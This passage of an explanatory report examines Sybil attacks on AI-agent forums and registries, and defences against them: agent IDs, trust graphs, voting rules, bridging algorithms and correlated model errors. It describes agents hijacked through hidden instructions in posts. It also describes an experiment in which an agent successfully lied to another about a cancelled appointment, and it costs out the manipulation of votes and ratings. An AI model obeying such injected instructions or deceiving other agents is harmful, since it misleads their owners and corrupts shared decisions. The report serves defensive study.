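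A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at that address. The draft states explicitly that it does not show who operates the agent or whether the agent is benign. An operator can abandon one address and set up another, and the protocol does not try to stop this, because it is for honest bots that want sites to recognise them. A signature also does not show that a language model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity just as well.

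ERC-8004 is a set of public blockchain registries, launched in January 2026, where agents from different organisations can look each other up. One registry gives each agent a permanent entry that belongs to a wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account. Another records reviews from those who say they have dealt with the agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains by 13 May. On each blockchain, between 3% and 15% of agents had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Most of the others were placeholders.

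It is hard to tell from the wallets who the owners are. Anyone can open a new wallet for each agent, so an operator with a thousand agents may appear as a thousand owners. The top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain, but the lower figure may not mean that ownership is more even there. Honest owners have the opposite problem. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes an agent that its author runs on three blockchains, with no way to prove there that the three entries belong together.

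ERC-8004 bars owners from reviewing their own agents, but it identifies an owner only by their registered address, so an owner can get around the rule with a new wallet. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, a review costs about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged reviews would leave 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no reviews.

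A shared source of money doesn't prove a shared owner. Unrelated customers who withdraw from the same exchange could also have a common source, so the percentages may include innocent reviewers. In the largest groups, however, the reviewers also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

Some schemes try to tie agents to people. World has extended its iris-based proof of personhood to agents. Meta described Moltbook's registry as one where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". But owners had verified only a small share of the agents, and verification linked those agents only to X accounts. Moltbook's new terms make users responsible for their agents, but this means little if the forum can't find the user. Linking agents to Facebook or Instagram accounts instead would not solve the problem,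 since autonomous influence campaigns opened fake accounts on both in 2026.

Payment companies can more easily link an agent to a responsible owner because banks already know who their customers are. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

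| Scheme | What a valid ID shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The sender holds a key published at a web address | Who runs the address, and how many others they run |
| ERC-8004 | A wallet controls this registry entry | Who controls the wallet, and whether the agent works |
| Moltbook's check through X | Somebody claimed the agent from an X account | Whether that person has other X accounts |
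| Agent Pay | A cardholder authorised an agent to buy | Whether the cardholder has other cards |
| Personhood credential linked to an agent | A distinct person enrolled | Whether that person still controls the credential |

Only the personhood credential is designed to limit how many owners one person can appear to be.

### Why attribution alone does not stop the attack

In the earlier example, forum members voted 1,100 to 900 against recommending a piece of software. An operator then adds 201 agents, all with valid IDs that name the same owner. If the forum counts one vote per agent, the operator wins 1,101 to 1,100, even though the forum can see from the IDs that all 201 added votes came from one owner's agents.

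If the forum pools the votes of each owner's agents, the operator needs 201 owners. But if an owner is just an X account or a wallet, the operator can get that many for almost nothing and achieve the same result. An agent ID therefore stops a Sybil attack only if owners are scarce and the forum limits what each owner's agents can do together.

South and colleagues suggest that model companies could act as identity providers, which would be convenient because they already have accounts for their users. But Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh behind 29 Claude accounts, so treating each account as a separate owner would have given that person 29 votes.

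A forum where owner identities are scarce could limit each owner's agents in several ways. The table compares the cost of the 201 votes under four rules, using the earlier figures of $14 for the highest rent at Idena and $50 for a BrightID account. Each honest owner casts one vote. Under the rising fee, an owner's first vote is free, the second costs $1, the third $2, and so on.

| Rule | If owner identities are free | At $14 each | At $50 each |
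|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent votes | $0 | $14 | $50 |
| One vote per owner | $0 | $2,814 | $10,050 |
| Up to five votes per owner | $0 | $574 | $2,050 |
| Rising fee | $0 | $965 | $1,910 |

One vote per owner is by far the hardest rule to defeat. The quota of five is weaker because it favours owners who use every vote. An operator with cheap agents will always do this, but most honest owners do not. If all 2,000 honest owners also cast five votes, the margin would be 1,000 instead of 200, and the operator would again need 201 owners.

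The rising fee looks severe at first, since one owner would pay $20,100 for 201 votes. But the operator can spread them over several owners. If an identity costs *c* dollars and casts *v* votes, the average cost of a vote is:

*c* / *v* + (*v* − 1) / 2

The average cost per vote is lowest when *v*, the number of votes cast with each identity, is about √(2*c*), where *c* is the price of an identity. If an identity costs $50, the operator's cheapest option is to cast ten votes with each, at an average of $9.50 per vote. A steeper fee would push that average towards what a vote would cost under a limit of one vote per owner. The fee also lets honest owners buy influence. An owner with twelve agents, like Ana, could have them all vote for $66, which is a trivial expense for a company but could matter to a student.

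Xiong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the fake reviews. They recommend limiting influence per owner rather than per address, and grouping reviewers by verified identity or by the source of their money. Grouping by source of money needs no identity checks, but an operator who knows about it can evade it by funding each wallet separately.

None of these rules limits persuasion, for which one agent with one owner can be enough.

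### Stolen keys, hijacked agents and shell companies

An attacker can also impersonate existing owners. Signed posts would not have protected Moltbook's agents if the signing keys had been in its open database, because a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like the owner's.

Web Bot Auth offers a slow remedy for a stolen key. The operator removes the key from its published list, but a site may keep accepting it until the site refreshes its copy of the list, and the example list in the draft allows copies to last a day. Meunier and Major therefore recommend short-lived signatures, but a thief with the key can still produce new ones that a site will accept until it refreshes its copy.

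An attacker can hijack an agent without its key. If Wren reads a post with hidden instructions and obeys them, it signs the resulting comment itself, with Ana's valid permission. Narrow permissions limit the damage, since an agent that may only post reviews cannot spend money, but they don't stop a Sybil attacker who only wants it to post a review.

Pooling helps here too, because hijacking all twelve of Ana's agents gives an attacker only one vote. But an attacker could reach many owners at once. The Zenity Labs researchers drew more than 1,000 agent installations to their website within a week. If hostile instructions had worked on a fifth of them, and each had a separate owner, the attacker would have had about 200 votes, and 201 would have reversed the result.

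Closed groups of agents may not check identity. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, found that such systems commonly recognise an agent by its place in the workflow, so any program that responds from that place passes as the agent.

If somebody hijacks an agent, its ID can point to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that relying on weak IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They argue that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. A forum that bans Ana for posts by her agent, Wren, should at least let her show that somebody had hijacked it.

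An owner can also be a company, and one person can set up many companies. Fifty shell companies, each with a valid registration and a few agents, would look like fifty responsible owners. There is little direct evidence of this on agent forums so far, though the fresh wallets on ERC-8004 serve the same purpose much more cheaply. Reid and colleagues would tie agents to people instead, with at most one root credential per person. A forum could require each company to name a person who controls it, and count the company's agents under that person. An operator could still pay strangers to act as directors, much as Idena's operators paid people to solve puzzles.

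### What a responsible owner adds

Even when IDs do not prevent an attack, they can make it easier to deal with afterwards. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes five layers of software around an agent's dealings with others. The bottom layer provides verifiable identities, with each message signed and tied to a known owner. The next three layers deliver messages in order, screen them and enforce the rules of a task. In the top layer, institutions inspect signed records of conversations and can revoke an offender's access.

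Their experiments show why identity is only the bottom layer. In one, an agent arranging a meeting falsely told another that an existing appointment was cancelled. The lie worked in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one used Claude Opus 4.8, although the researchers had refined the attack only on GPT-5.4. A signature would have shown which agent lied, but it would not have made the other agent more sceptical.

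In another experiment, five students' agents each asked a professor's agent about one day of the week, and an adversary combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's calendar. Each request looked reasonable. The agents did belong to different owners, so a forum that pooled votes by owner would have counted them as five independent participants.

Signed records would let investigators reconstruct a Sybil attack, and the threat of losing access might deter future ones. But bans, like votes, work only if one owner can't easily obtain several identities. If a banned owner can return the same afternoon under a new identity, the only penalty is the price of that identity.

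### Anonymous owners and agents without IDs

Someone who runs an agent to discuss an illness or criticise a government has good reason to keep their name from the forum. Meunier and Major advise against signing keys that represent an individual, because sites could use them to track that person. South and colleagues acknowledge that an identity provider could track an owner's agents across services, and suggest using a different pseudonym for each service.

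Pseudonyms are enough for pooling the votes of one owner's agents, since the forum needs to know only that the agents share an owner. The delegation token could refer to the code from a personhood credential instead of a name. But a pseudonymous owner is responsible only in a limited sense, because the forum can ban the code but cannot contact the owner about a malfunctioning agent, and an injured person cannot sue. An issuer could keep the owner's real name and release it only to a court. Chan and colleagues warn that a database of these names could leak, or that an overreaching government could demand it.

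When an agent runs on a downloaded model, no company can vouch for which model it is. This is less of a problem than it seems, because in South and colleagues' delegation scheme the owner signs the permission. These agents still lack a trusted issuer of IDs. Both Chan and colleagues and Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that gave millions of websites the certificates they need for secure connections. A similar service could give an ID to every agent run at home, but Let's Encrypt checks only that somebody controls a web address, not how many addresses they have. Free, automatic IDs would therefore let nearly every agent be attributed to an owner, but one person could still appear as many owners.

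Many agents will carry no ID. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that not all browsing agents identify themselves, which makes voluntary schemes ineffective against those that don't. A forum also can't treat a missing signature as a sign of guilt. Most web requests are unsigned, including those from people, so Meunier and Major conclude that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. If a forum also admits people, an operator can leave the IDs off its agents and pass them off as human visitors.

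Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs but limit how fast they can act. A forum could let them post slowly and reserve votes for identified owners. Limiting each account would not be enough, because an operator could get around the limit by opening more accounts. The forum would have to limit accounts without IDs as a group, for example to a tenth of the comments in a thread. An honest newcomer without an ID would then compete with the operator's whole fleet for that share.

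## Can a forum limit the effect of fake accounts without identifying anyone?

A forum that admits accounts without IDs can't tell which of them share an owner, but it may be able to make the extra accounts less useful. It could give weight only to accounts with ties to known members, adopt a voting rule under which an owner gains nothing by voting more than once, charge for each account, or reward agreement among accounts that usually disagree. None of these methods requires a name or an eye scan, but each turns away some honest participants.

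### How trust spreads from one known account

In a trust graph, each account is a point, and a link joins two accounts that trust each other. An operator can create any number of fakes and freely link them to one another. But a link between a fake and an honest account, called an attack edge, exists only if somebody honest trusts the fake. A thousand fakes may therefore have very few links to the rest of the forum.

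Suppose Ruth, Sam, Tara and Vic are honest and all trust each other. An operator runs four fakes, F1 to F4, links them all to each other, and persuades Vic to trust F1. The forum's staff know that Ruth is genuine, so they give her 1,000 points. At each step, every account divides all its points equally among the accounts it is linked to. After any number of steps, an account's share of the points is the probability that a random walk of that many steps from Ruth ends there.

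| Account | Links | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Points per link after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 306 | 185 | 62 |
| Sam | 3 | 0 | 333 | 194 | 222 | 74 |
| Tara | 3 | 0 | 333 | 194 | 222 | 74 |
| Vic | 4 | 0 | 333 | 222 | 252 | 63 |
| F1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 56 | 14 |
| F2, F3 and F4, each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 7 |

After three steps, the fakes are half of the accounts but hold only 12% of the points, because those points could reach them only through Vic. Dividing each account's points by its number of links, so that popular accounts gain no advantage, puts every honest account well above every fake. The walk has to stop early because, if it continued indefinitely, every account would end up with 38 points per link and the ranking would be useless.

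This is essentially SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues tested on Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012). About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts Tuenti inspected after users reported them. If an operator places *g* attack edges at random in a well-connected network of *n* accounts, the number of fakes that outrank honest members grows at most in proportion to *g* log *n*, regardless of how many fakes the operator creates.

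*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) describes an older design that needs no central staff. Each account decides in advance which link a route will leave by, depending on the link it arrived by. A member accepts a newcomer only if the newcomer's route crosses the member's own. Two routes that pass along the same link in the same direction merge and stay merged, so every route that starts at F1, F2, F3 or F4 and reaches Vic follows the same path from there. These routes can differ only in how many steps they have left, so routes of *w* steps let in at most *w* fakes per attack edge.

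In a simulated network of a million members, SybilGuard would admit about 2,000 fakes per attack edge. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced this number to about 10 by using many short routes instead of long ones. To outnumber the million honest members, an operator would need about 500 attack edges under SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit.

### What if agents will befriend anyone?

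All three guarantees apply per attack edge, so they are useful only if attack edges are scarce. SybilGuard was designed for links between colleagues or relatives who trust each other not to launch an attack. Suppose each fake in the small example instead makes one honest friend, with F1 befriending Ruth. After three steps, the fakes hold 44% of the points. F1 has 156 points, as many as Sam and more than Ruth's 94.

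Fake accounts have made friends easily on real social networks. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied more than 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese network with 120 million users. People accepted 26% of the fakes' friend requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users, but the fakes sent so many that they still made many friends. Over 70% of the fakes had no link to any other fake, so they did not form the separate cluster that these methods look for. Even the largest connected group, of 63,541 fakes, had 9.8 million links to ordinary users (attack edges), 73 times as many as among its own members. A limit of 10 fakes per attack edge would therefore admit 98 million fakes.

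Operators could also buy these links. In *Íntegro*, Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) cite a price of $26 or less for connecting fakes to 1,000 users. At that rate, the 100,000 links needed to defeat SybilLimit would cost at most $2,600, though Yu and colleagues would not have counted such casual contacts as trust.

*Íntegro* is an attempt to fix SybilRank. It predicts which honest users are likely to accept strangers, from features such as their number of friends, and gives less weight to those users' links. An operator can disguise a fake account but cannot control how the people it befriends behave. In a later test at Tuenti, 95% of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were fake, compared with 43% for SybilRank. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes Facebook's SybilEdge, which also relies on people's judgement. It uses data on who accepts and who refuses a new account's friend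 requests, and reached an AUC above 0.9 for accounts that had sent only a few requests.

Both repairs depend on some people being warier than others. If agents accept every polite approach, there is no difference in wariness to measure, and the operator can create an attack edge with a single message. At the earlier estimate of $180 for 300,000 comments, 100,000 messages would cost about $60.

There is little direct evidence of how often agents accept approaches from fake accounts, and no figure comparable to the 26% acceptance rate on Renren. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which agents chose partners similar to themselves and trusted each other more when they shared values. A fake account can exploit this by reading an agent's posts and professing the same values in its first message.

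Replies are a poor substitute for declared trust. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that when one agent on Moltbook had replied to another, the other had ever replied back in only about 20% of cases, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. Requiring replies in both directions would therefore discard most of the links between agents. But if one-way replies counted, a fake account could gain trust by asking a question that drew replies.

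The methods also assume that honest members are well connected, so that a short walk from Ruth can reach all of them. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in three real networks. But *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) reports that walks often spread more slowly than the theory assumes, and that the results improve greatly when researchers first delete the members with the fewest links, as they did in SybilGuard's evaluation. A real forum using these methods would shut out honest members with few links, along with newcomers who know nobody.

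Isolated communities have a similar problem. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents formed strongly separate groups, so trust that started in one group might barely reach the others. SybilRank addresses this by starting from known accounts in every large community. On Tuenti, this required inspecting only about 100 accounts by hand in a network of 11 million. A forum could also restrict the graph to links that take effort, such as owners vouching for each other or agents completing paid work together. These links would be harder to fake but less common.

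### Why a single reputation score is easy to inflate

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation score can resist Sybil attacks. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and ratings, not on which account is which. A plain count of upvotes, like Moltbook's karma, is symmetric, and so is an agent's average review.

The reason is that an operator can copy the whole forum. If it has 9,000 members, the operator creates 9,000 fakes and has them rate each other exactly as the real members do. The fake that corresponds to the most respected member must then get the same score as that member, because a symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, which is the same in the copy. At 18 cents per persona, the text for the copy would cost $1,620 a month. In practice, a few dozen fakes praising one account would probably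 be enough.

Cheng and Friedman also showed that scores measured from a chosen starting account can resist fake accounts. Traupman describes one such method, based on maximum flow. It gives each link a limited capacity and scores an account by how much trust could flow to it from the starting account. If Vic's link to F1 has a capacity of one unit, no fake reachable only through that link can score more than one, however many other fakes praise it.

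This protects each score but not a count of votes. A thousand fakes behind the link could each score one if the forum measured them separately. To count votes safely, the forum has to send the trust for all the voters through the pipes at the same time, so that the link can carry only one vote in total.

Scores of this kind also raise a political problem, because somebody must choose the starting point. If every agent starts from itself, the forum has no common ranking and a newcomer has no basis for judging anyone. If the staff choose, friends of their friends have a permanent advantage. The theory is also still developing. Seuken and Parkes had concluded that reputation systems with three particular properties can't prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks, but Stannat, Ileri and colleagues found that this conclusion no longer holds under a stricter definition of what counts as a benefit.

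### What would a cheat-proof vote look like?

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting through extra identities. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified all the rules that have this property when identities are free, treat the options alike and never penalise anyone for taking part. With two options, the best such rule follows a unanimous vote and otherwise decides by coin toss.

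To see why, suppose five voters are deciding whether to recommend a program, and three are in favour. At two votes to two, the rule must treat the options alike, so each wins with a probability of 50%. A third supporter's vote can't lower the chance of a recommendation, because that voter would then do better to stay away. It can't raise the chance either, because one of the first two supporters could then gain by casting the third vote under a false name. So the chance must still be 50% at three votes to two.

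By the same reasoning, a vote of four to one must give the same result as one to one, which is another coin toss. Only a vote of five to nothing avoids a coin toss, because removing supporters one at a time leaves a single unopposed vote, never a tie.

A cost per identity improves matters considerably. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each person vote once for free and charge *c* for every further vote, where *c* is a fraction of what winning is worth to a voter. When each side has at least one vote, the most responsive rule chooses the leading option with probability:

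*P* = ½ + *c* × (lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most *c* and costs *c*, so casting one never leaves a voter better off. The table shows the results for five voters when *c* is 0.15. The last column uses a stricter rule that Wagman and Conitzer designed for groups of voters who share the cost of extra identities.

| Votes | Identities are free | Each extra vote costs 0.15 | The same, if groups share costs |
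|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 50% | 95% | 77.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |

In larger votes, the lead is usually big enough to decide the outcome. If winning the earlier vote of 1,100 to 900 is worth $5,000 to each voter and another identity costs $14, *c* is 0.0028, and the lead of 200 makes the majority certain to win. If another identity cost $2, the majority would win with a probability of 58%, and at 18 cents the probability would be 50.7%.

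However, the forum has to guess what winning is worth to the most determined voter. For a government that valued the result at $5 million, $14 would be trivial, and a rule that still left it no reason to cheat would give the majority only a 50.06% chance of winning. Groups are also a serious problem. With *c* at 0.1 and opinion split anywhere between one third and two thirds, the rule for groups eventually picks the wrong option at least 40% of the time, however many people vote. Members might also refuse to accept a coin toss after most of them had voted the same way.

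Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) assume that a forum can reduce the number of false identities but not eliminate them. They look for a way to get the right outcome with high probability, and then to test statistically whether the outcome was right.

### Making change harder than standing still

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon avoid the coin toss by favouring the status quo and requiring a supermajority to change it, an approach summarised in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017, since revised). The aim is to stop fake accounts from forcing a change that most genuine voters oppose or blocking one that genuine voters want.

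Suppose 200 of 1,000 votes are fake. Most of the 800 genuine voters support a change only if at least 401 of them vote for it. Since all 200 fakes may also vote for it, the forum should require 601 votes, or just over 60%. In general, if a share σ of the votes is fake, the required share is just over:

(1 + σ) / 2

The fakes can also vote against a change, and then 601 of the 800 genuine voters, about 75%, would have to support it for it to pass. As σ rises, the threshold rises and the genuine share of voters falls, until the two are equal at σ = 1/3. Beyond that point, the fakes can block a change even if every genuine voter wants it.

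If accounts are free, an attacker can easily create enough fakes to reach one third. On a forum with 9,000 honest members, that would take 4,500 fakes, and their text would cost $810 a month. The share also has to be measured among the votes cast, because some honest members may not vote. *Safe Voting* (2020) therefore deals with fakes and abstention together. If 10% of accounts are fake and all of them vote, but only half of the honest members do, 18% of the votes are fake.

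This rule suits decisions with a safe default, such as leaving a program off a recommended list. It shuts out people who need something to change. An operator who is content with the current list only needs enough fake accounts to block changes to it.

### Deposits, limits and waiting periods

Most forums use simpler rules that add a cost to each account. The table applies four of these rules to an operator who wants 1,000 accounts, using the prices given earlier of 18 cents a month for text and $3 a month for a prepaid phone number.

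| Rule | What 1,000 accounts would need | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|
| $10 refundable deposit | $10,000 up front, most of it recoverable | Owners with little money or no private way to pay |
| Ten posts a day | Nothing extra, and they can still post 10,000 times a day | Busy agents with real work to do |
| Six months' membership | $1,080 for text while they wait | Newcomers, including witnesses to a recent event |
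| Verified phone number | $3,000 a month | People without a number from an accepted carrier |

A deposit works only if the forum catches fakes. The detector in the earlier example flags 88% of fake accounts and 11% of honest ones. A forum that used it and kept a $10 deposit from every flagged account would take an average of $8.80 from each fake and $1.10 from each honest member. If the detector missed every fake, the fakes' operator would get all the money back. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues warn that asking for payment or sensitive information can scare away many users.

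Limits on activity worked on Renren because people send friend requests slowly. A threshold of 40 requests an hour caught about 70% of fake accounts there without flagging any ordinary user. An honest agent could easily send 40 in an hour, so the same threshold would flag legitimate accounts in a forum of agents.

Waiting periods deter impulsive operators much more than patient ones, since fakes can behave well for months before an attack.

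### Counting agreement between opponents

A forum can also change what counts as support. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on X, lets users write a short note under a misleading post and lets others rate how helpful it is. X publishes the notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful, rather than those with the most votes. This approach is called bridging. Meta has adopted the same kind of algorithm, and TikTok and Google run similar systems.

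Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the central formula. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 is helpful, 0.5 is somewhat helpful and 0 is not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ measures how generously the user rates. The viewpoints of the user and the note, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, are positions on a scale that the algorithm infers from who agrees with whom. The scale usually follows the political left-right divide. The note's support that viewpoint can't explain is *i*ₙ. X publishes a note only if *i*ₙ is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

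Suppose μ is 0.2 and every user's generosity is 0.1. Two users on the left, at −0.5, rate a note helpful, and two on the right, at +0.5, rate it not helpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly if *i*ₙ is 0.2 and *f*ₙ is −1:

- For the left, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + (−0.5 × −1) = 1
- For the right, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + (0.5 × −1) = 0

The note scores 0.2 and stays hidden. If 98 fake accounts on the left also rate it helpful, the same values still fit perfectly, so its score does not change. But if an operator has two accounts that the algorithm places on the right, and both rate the note helpful, the average rating on the right rises from 0 to 0.5. The best fit is now an *i*ₙ of 0.45, and the note appears. The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero, so a few ratings have less effect than in this example.

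### Can one operator play both sides?

The algorithm infers an account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so an operator can choose which viewpoint each fake account appears to hold. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes as a person with a particular viewpoint would. The accounts' inferred viewpoints spread across most of the scale, from −0.4 to 0.4. An operator could then have all the accounts support one note, and the algorithm would count their agreement as a consensus between opponents.

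Using real ratings, the researchers calculated how many extra ratings would push each recent note over the threshold. Fewer than ten would be enough for up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median. That figure assumes that the operator's accounts can take any viewpoint on the scale, and it falls to 7.0% if they are limited to the viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached. In rare cases, the best way to raise a note's score was to rate it "not helpful", because such a rating from an extreme account can make the note look less partisan than it is.

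Ten accounts with phone numbers would cost about $30 for a month, and casting the votes would cost about 50 cents. X responded by calculating a second score for each note, using only ratings it had asked contributors to provide. If the second score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note stays hidden. An operator can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of accounts, the operator would need 100 times as many, and the cost would rise to about $3,000 per note.

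The researchers tested the core formula without X's other safeguards, one of which checks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together. A manipulated note would also attract more ratings once it appeared, and could then stop being shown. The hundredfold increase comes from a cost model, not from observing attackers. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X's parent company.

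Hiding a true note may be as valuable to an operator as promoting a false one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that in simulations, when about 20% of raters coordinated against notes with a particular slant, they suppressed every helpful note with that slant and left the others untouched. In a system with many thousands of raters, 20% is a lot of raters, but few people rate any single note.

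One proposed improvement estimates how reliable each rater is and gives unreliable ones less weight. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) corrupted between 1,000 and 100,000 of 172,780 real raters and separated them from the honest ones with an AUC of at least 0.95. But the corrupted raters voted at random, always voted "helpful" or followed their ideology. An operator's accounts could rate ordinary notes sensibly for months and vote dishonestly only on the note the operator cares about.

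Bridging also has drawbacks for honest users. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, only 7.9% of notes had earned helpful status, while 88.1% still needed more ratings. An accurate note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it. The single scale can also fail to represent people whose disagreements do not follow the main political divide. Selvam and colleagues considered adding more scales but warn that the algorithm might treat differences in tone or humour as differences of opinion.

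### AI writers, human judges

X has let AI programs write Community Notes, but people decide which ones appear. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one such program between November 2025 and January 2026. The program published 1,614 notes, and raters across the political spectrum judged them more favourably than human notes on the same posts. In February 2026, X began using its own model, Grok, to draft notes that contributors rate and help revise, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

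*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI notes have increased the speed and number of helpful notes. It also cites a news report that eight bots were writing half of all notes. This concentration would be more worrying among raters, because writing a note does not publish it. But raters' approval measures what both sides find convincing, so a model that is good at winning approval for true notes could presumably win it for some false ones too.

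On an agent forum, the judges would also be agents. The main divide among them might be between models or instructions rather than opinions, so the algorithm could count agreement between two models as agreement between opponents. An operator with accounts on both models could produce that agreement. Sampling the judges, as X does, would still help, because the operator would need many more accounts to be sure that the forum asked enough of them. It would not help if a planted agent had already persuaded honest agents on both sides that a false claim was true, because their ratings would be sincere and the agreement between opponents real.

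## How can an honest agent judge a discussion it cannot trust?

A voting rule can protect a forum's rankings, but an agent reading a thread still has to decide what to believe. Suppose an owner asks an agent to find a backup program, and 20 accounts on a forum say the same program has never lost a file. The agent cannot see who runs the accounts, so it first needs to estimate how strongly their agreement supports the claim.

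### How many independent voices are there?

In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish published a correction for survey answers that resemble each other, such as those of neighbours. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to language models:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of voices and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. With 100 voices and an *r* of 0.3, the effective number is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so adding more voices barely helps, and a thousand would still count as about 3.3.

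The formula measures how noisy the average of the voices is, not how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a group whose members all copy one signal with probability *r* and otherwise decide independently. If each of the 100 voices is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 70% of the time when they copy and nearly always when they don't, or about 91% overall. A majority of three independent voices would be right only 78% of the time. The effective number is therefore more useful for warning against counting repetitions than for predicting accuracy.

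### Why unanimity can be weak evidence

On an open forum, the agent must also allow that one operator may control every account. Suppose 20 accounts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and all say yes. If they are independent, the probability of this is 0.7²⁰ when the correct answer is yes and 0.3²⁰ when it is no, so their agreement should multiply the agent's odds in favor of yes by about 23 million.

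Now suppose there is a 1% chance that one operator controls all 20 and would make them say yes whether the claim is true or false. The probability that all 20 agree becomes:

- If the claim is true, 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.7²⁰ = 0.01079
- If the claim is false, 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3²⁰ = 0.01000

The ratio is now only 1.08 to 1, so an agent that started at 50% should move to about 52%. It should also be about 96% sure that an operator is behind the agreement, because 20 honest agents with this accuracy would almost never be unanimous.

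| Voices that all agree | Shift if they are independent | Shift with a 1% chance of one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 10 | 4,784 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 20 | 23 million to 1 | 1.08 to 1 |

Five unanimous voices are better evidence than 20 under these assumptions. On an easier question, where honest voices are right 99% of the time, unanimity is normal, so 20 unanimous voices would shift the odds by 82 to 1. The 1% chance of an operator limits the shift to 100 to 1, however many voices agree.

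The example assumes that an operator controls either all the voices or none, and is equally likely to push true and false claims. If operators mostly push false ones, unanimity could even count against a claim. A few dissenting voices would not prove that the discussion is genuine, since an operator who knows this arithmetic can script them.

### Honest models share mistakes

Agents with different owners can also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

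Kohli measured the effective number directly by having nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answers came from the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about 2 when the models chose the better of two responses.

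In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected a correct minority on about 14% of them.

An agent can reduce this problem by consulting models that tend to fail on different questions, but choosing models from different companies is not a reliable way to find them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their answers to open-ended prompts compressed together, much as researchers compared account histories on Ethereum. They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on separate tests. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and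 the least similar 0.086, so choosing dissimilar models roughly halved the shared failures above chance but did not eliminate them.

### Answer before reading

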